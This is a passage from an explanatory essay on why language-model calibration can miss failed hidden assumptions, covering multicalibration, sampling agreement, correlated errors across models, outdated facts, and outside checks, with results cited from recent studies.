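Checking calibration exposes the mistake if assumption H often fails. Someone who graded a hundred such answers would find about fifty right, although the model stated 95% confidence. When H usually holds, calibration can look good even though the model never examines the assumption.

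### How averages hide a failed assumption

Suppose H holds for 98% of 10,000 questions, and the model reports 95% confidence every time.

| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 9,800 | 9,310 | 95% | 95% |
| Assumption fails | 200 | 10 | 5% | 95% |
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,320 | 93.2% | 95% |

Overall, the model's confidence is 1.8 points too high, but on the 200 exceptions it is 90 points too high. Those exceptions are 2% of the questions and account for 190 of the 680 errors, or 28%.

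A test of ordinary size would probably miss this. In a sample of 200 questions, about four would be exceptions, and chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by nearly two points. Adjusting the model's confidence doesn't help much. A developer who lowers every 95% confidence rating to 93.2% brings the overall calibration error to zero, but the confidence on the exceptions is still 88 points too high.

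Whether the model should have done better depends on the information it had. If nothing in the question or the model's memory distinguishes the exceptions, 93.2% is the best confidence it can give. If the user mentions Aldern and the model has learned that Aldern has two bridges, it could have lowered its confidence but didn't. The overall calibration score is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the model overlooked a reason for doubt.

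Some tests also leave out questions where a learned assumption is likely to be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its factual tests do not cover claims whose truth changes over time.

### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to check calibration separately for different kinds of question. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a strict version called multicalibration, out of concern that a predictor could be accurate on average but unfair to some groups of people. It requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a specified collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group g and confidence level p, the condition is

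P(correct | confidence = p and the question is in g) = p

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They point out that a model could be overconfident about citations to mathematical papers and underconfident about state capitals, and still be perfectly calibrated overall. The basic algorithm takes a set of graded answers and finds the group and confidence level with the largest calibration error, allowing for the group's size. It then shifts the confidence of those answers to remove the error, and repeats until no large error remains.

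Prompts lack the obvious groups found in medical or financial records, such as age and sex, so Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts with similar content and also had the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. In the bridge example, a useful question would be whether the town has more than one bridge. The 200 exceptions might belong to a group of 400 questions about such towns, in which half the users mean the road bridge. Multicalibration would then lower the model's confidence in that group from 95% to 50%.

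This only works if someone thinks to ask about the number of bridges. Each group also needs enough graded answers, and 400 questions out of 10,000 would give only about 20 in a sample of 500. Detommaso and colleagues warn that corrections based on very small groups may not hold for new data.

The obvious way to divide the questions can also be wrong. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two models how likely they were to answer a question correctly before they answered it. Some questions were English trivia, some were the same trivia translated into Marathi, an Indian language, and 201 were about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported.

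| Calibration error before answering | English trivia | Translated into Marathi | Local Marathi facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

A developer who compared English with translated Marathi would have found almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and a modest one for Claude. Both models did much worse on questions about local facts, although Kale cautions that those questions also differed from the trivia in other ways. If local questions made up 2% of an otherwise English trivia test, Claude's overall calibration error would rise from 0.071 to at most about 0.077.

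### Asking the same model again

Sampling several answers doesn't reveal that H is an assumption if every answer is based on it. The share of samples that agree then estimates P(A | H), and taking fifty samples instead of ten only makes that estimate more precise. But sampling can expose an assumption that varies between samples. If the chatbot assumed the railway bridge half the time, its answers would split between two months.

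Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from common misconceptions learned in training and from systematic failures of reasoning, and write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

Consistent errors can be very common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a class assignment in which 53 graduate students each drew fifty samples per question from OpenAI models. On a set of advanced science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, and when at least 80% of its samples agreed, their answer was wrong 36% of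 the time.

The students wrote their own prompts, so the errors do not all come from one unlucky wording. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested it. But these models are no longer current, and Ding found that some of the agreement arose because the models tended to choose options in certain positions. Asking the mini model to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, but agreement became at most slightly better at predicting which answers were right.

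### Asking a different model

A second model is a better check if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if from different companies.

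This doesn't prove that the models share a false belief. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, or the answer key may be wrong. Whatever the cause, a model used to check another can miss the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake. A calibration test graded this way can make confidence in a shared error look justified.

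There is a simple formula for how much independent evidence several models provide. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n(eff) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used it on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to choose the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were worth about 3/2.12, or 1.4. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of about 92% for the individual models.

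Adding weaker models can provide more independent evidence than adding another strong one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models made many more mistakes.

Models' errors are similarly correlated on other tasks. On numerical estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models, so thirty answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes all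 reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Disagreement between models may be more useful than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A lawyer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would therefore miss an error on at most 1.6% of all questions, though she would probably look up many that the best model had answered correctly. With fewer models, she would miss more errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems.

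### Facts that have gone out of date

If a model learned who coached a football team in 2022 and gives that name when asked about 2026, its answer relies on the assumption that the coach hasn't changed. The model recalled the name correctly, so it may have no sign that anything is wrong.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures of uncertainty could identify facts that had changed since a model's training, using six open models and 3,511 questions about coaches, heads of government, chairs and owners. Token probabilities, semantic entropy and probes for correctness all performed close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. A filter that rejected the most uncertain answers let through 55% of the outdated ones. Outdated answers were more uncertain on average than correct ones, but 31% of them were still more confident than a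 typical correct answer.

A linear probe trained to recognize changed facts reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. It can't have detected the changes, because they happened after the models were trained. Perhaps it picked up signs that a post often changes holders, or that its current holder had already served a long time. The models seem to make little use of this signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a closely related direction from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. The models apparently had some information about P(H) that didn't affect their confidence in A.

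Models also misjudge where their knowledge ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the models chose a value from a list. In a separate prompt, they chose a value and also selected whether they knew it or were guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

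Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on information from after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge up to early 2023. The developer's stated cutoff of December 2023 describes the training data, not how much of it the model retained. A user who relied on either the model's responses or the stated cutoff would have mistaken guesses for knowledge.

GPT-5 made the opposite mistake, claiming to know only 38% of the facts while getting 76% of the values right. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if the date were earlier, its claims to already know the outcomes fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A statement such as "I know this value" is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked whether its information is recent enough.

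### When doubt about the assumption reaches the confidence score

Calibration can help if the model's confidence accounts for P(H), the probability that its assumption holds. A model can lower its confidence in an old fact without knowing that the fact has changed, as long as it has the current date and a rough idea of how long such facts last. Suppose coaches leave at a constant rate and stay four years on average. Two years after training, the chance that a given coach is still there is e^(−2/4), or 61%. If the model is 95% sure that it remembers the name correctly, its confidence in the answer should be about 0.95 × 0.61 = 58%.

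*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) applies this idea in a system that predicts how long a fact will stay true and lowers confidence accordingly. This improved calibration on 322 questions whose answers could have changed between 2018 and 2021, though the system can still be overconfident when a fact changes sooner than predicted. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that language models' confidence and internal representations differ between facts that can change and facts that can't, so the models may already have some of the information they need for such predictions.

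Training can also make a model's confidence respond to missing evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to predict how often they would answer correctly when given different parts of the evidence. The tasks were medical diagnosis and questions that require several facts. The training reduced the Brier score by up to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. The models' confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much. If the missing evidence is what would support H, this training lets doubt about H lower the model's confidence in A.

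A less demanding approach is to ask the model what it is assuming, what else could be true or how its answer might be wrong. For the bridge question, a good reply would be "I assumed you meant the road bridge", followed by a confidence of about 50%.

Tests of such prompts have had mixed results. Tian and colleagues often got better calibration by asking for several candidate answers, but those answers can all share the same assumption, as "June", "July" and "August" do when they are all answers about the same bridge. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of P(True) that shows the model alternatives it has brainstormed, and found it worse than semantic entropy at spotting errors. Damani and colleagues' prompt to analyse uncertainty barely improved calibration.

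More specific prompts have sometimes done better. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues gave their models a list of situations that call for abstention. The yes-or-no questions that Detommaso and colleagues used also direct the model's attention to particular features of the prompt. Their system then used graded answers to work out how much each feature should change the confidence, rather than relying on the model's own estimate of that effect.

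Encouraging doubt can also make a model underconfident. If a model lists ten sound assumptions and gives each an independent 90% chance of being true, its estimates imply a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that all ten hold. In a related result, Wang and colleagues found that prompts that helped models catch false premises usually also made them object to sound ones more often.

Presenting an answer as someone else's can also reduce a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a group of wrong answers in which models had close to zero confidence when the user supplied them, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. However, models were generally less confident in users' answers, and their confidence did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

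### What outside checks can expose

An outside check is useful if it would give a different result when the assumption is false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the road bridge opened in 1931, and a guidebook gives that date. If a guidebook would give 1931 in 95% of cases where it is true and 10% of cases where it is false, the probability rises to

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.90

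If the guidebook's author relied on the same faulty source that misled the model, the guidebook might give 1931 in 90% of the cases where the date is false. The probability then rises only to 51%. The same applies to a second sample or a second model, which may repeat the error for the same reason.

Different checks suit different kinds of assumption:

| Check | Supplied assumption | Added assumption | Learned assumption | Framework assumption |
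|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | Good if a reliable document contradicts it | Can reveal a second meaning, but rarely which one the user intended | Good for outdated facts, unless the document repeats the error | Weak, because the assumption affects which documents the model trusts |
| Running code | Good for claims about what a program does | Good only if the wrong guess makes the program fail | Good for wrong beliefs about a programming language | Weak, because someone has already decided what counts as success |
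| Measurement or experiment | Good for physical claims | Good for guesses about the object, such as its size | Good even if every available text is wrong | Can show that a standard leads to bad predictions |
| Independent expert | Good if the expert knows the subject | Good for recognizing that a detail is missing | Good if the expert learned from different sources | Can suggest another standard, but may share the assumptions of the profession |

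Asking the user is the best way to check many of the assumptions a model adds. Running code can be misleading, because a command that deletes the wrong branch of a project may finish without an error. If the model writes its own tests, those tests can contain the same wrong guess.

Experiments are especially useful for testing learned assumptions because they don't depend on what people have written. The Wright brothers used a wind tunnel to find errors that they couldn't have found by searching texts that repeated Lilienthal's lift figures.

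Retrieval can also fail when a model finds the right document but doesn't use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models whose stored notes contained both an old fact and its correction. Including the old fact made the models less accurate than including an unrelated statement of the same length, and whenever the old fact turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the old fact. The corrections were invented and often contradicted well-known facts, so the models had some reason to distrust them and may handle real updates better.

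### Testing framework assumptions

Calibration is least informative about framework assumptions, because whoever grades the answers also relies on a standard of evidence. Suppose the Aldern chatbot uses newspaper stories to explain a hundred bridge failures, with 90% confidence in each explanation, and the answer key comes from the same newspapers. If the chatbot matches the key 90 times, it is perfectly calibrated by that standard, however often the newspapers were wrong. Engineers who graded the same answers against inspection reports might find only 60 correct.

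There is little evidence on whether models can question such standards, and most of it is indirect. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, whose work includes challenging assumptions and redesigning concepts. None was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with this. They complained that models were too neutral to take a position and too passive to push a conversation in a new direction. Those models are now more than two years old, and some of the philosophers had hardly used one before the interview. The interviews were also about whether models were useful to philosophers, rather than whether a model can examine its own standards.

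A more direct test could give a model a record of past cases in which newspapers and inspection reports disagreed about a repair, along with what later happened to each bridge. Experimenters would vary how often the newspapers had been right. A model that examines its standard should rely on newspapers less when their record is poor, but not when it is good, and should do the same for new bridges without being reminded. The test would still assume that what happened to a bridge is good evidence about its repair, and because of the regress of assumptions, any such test has to assume some standard while examining another.
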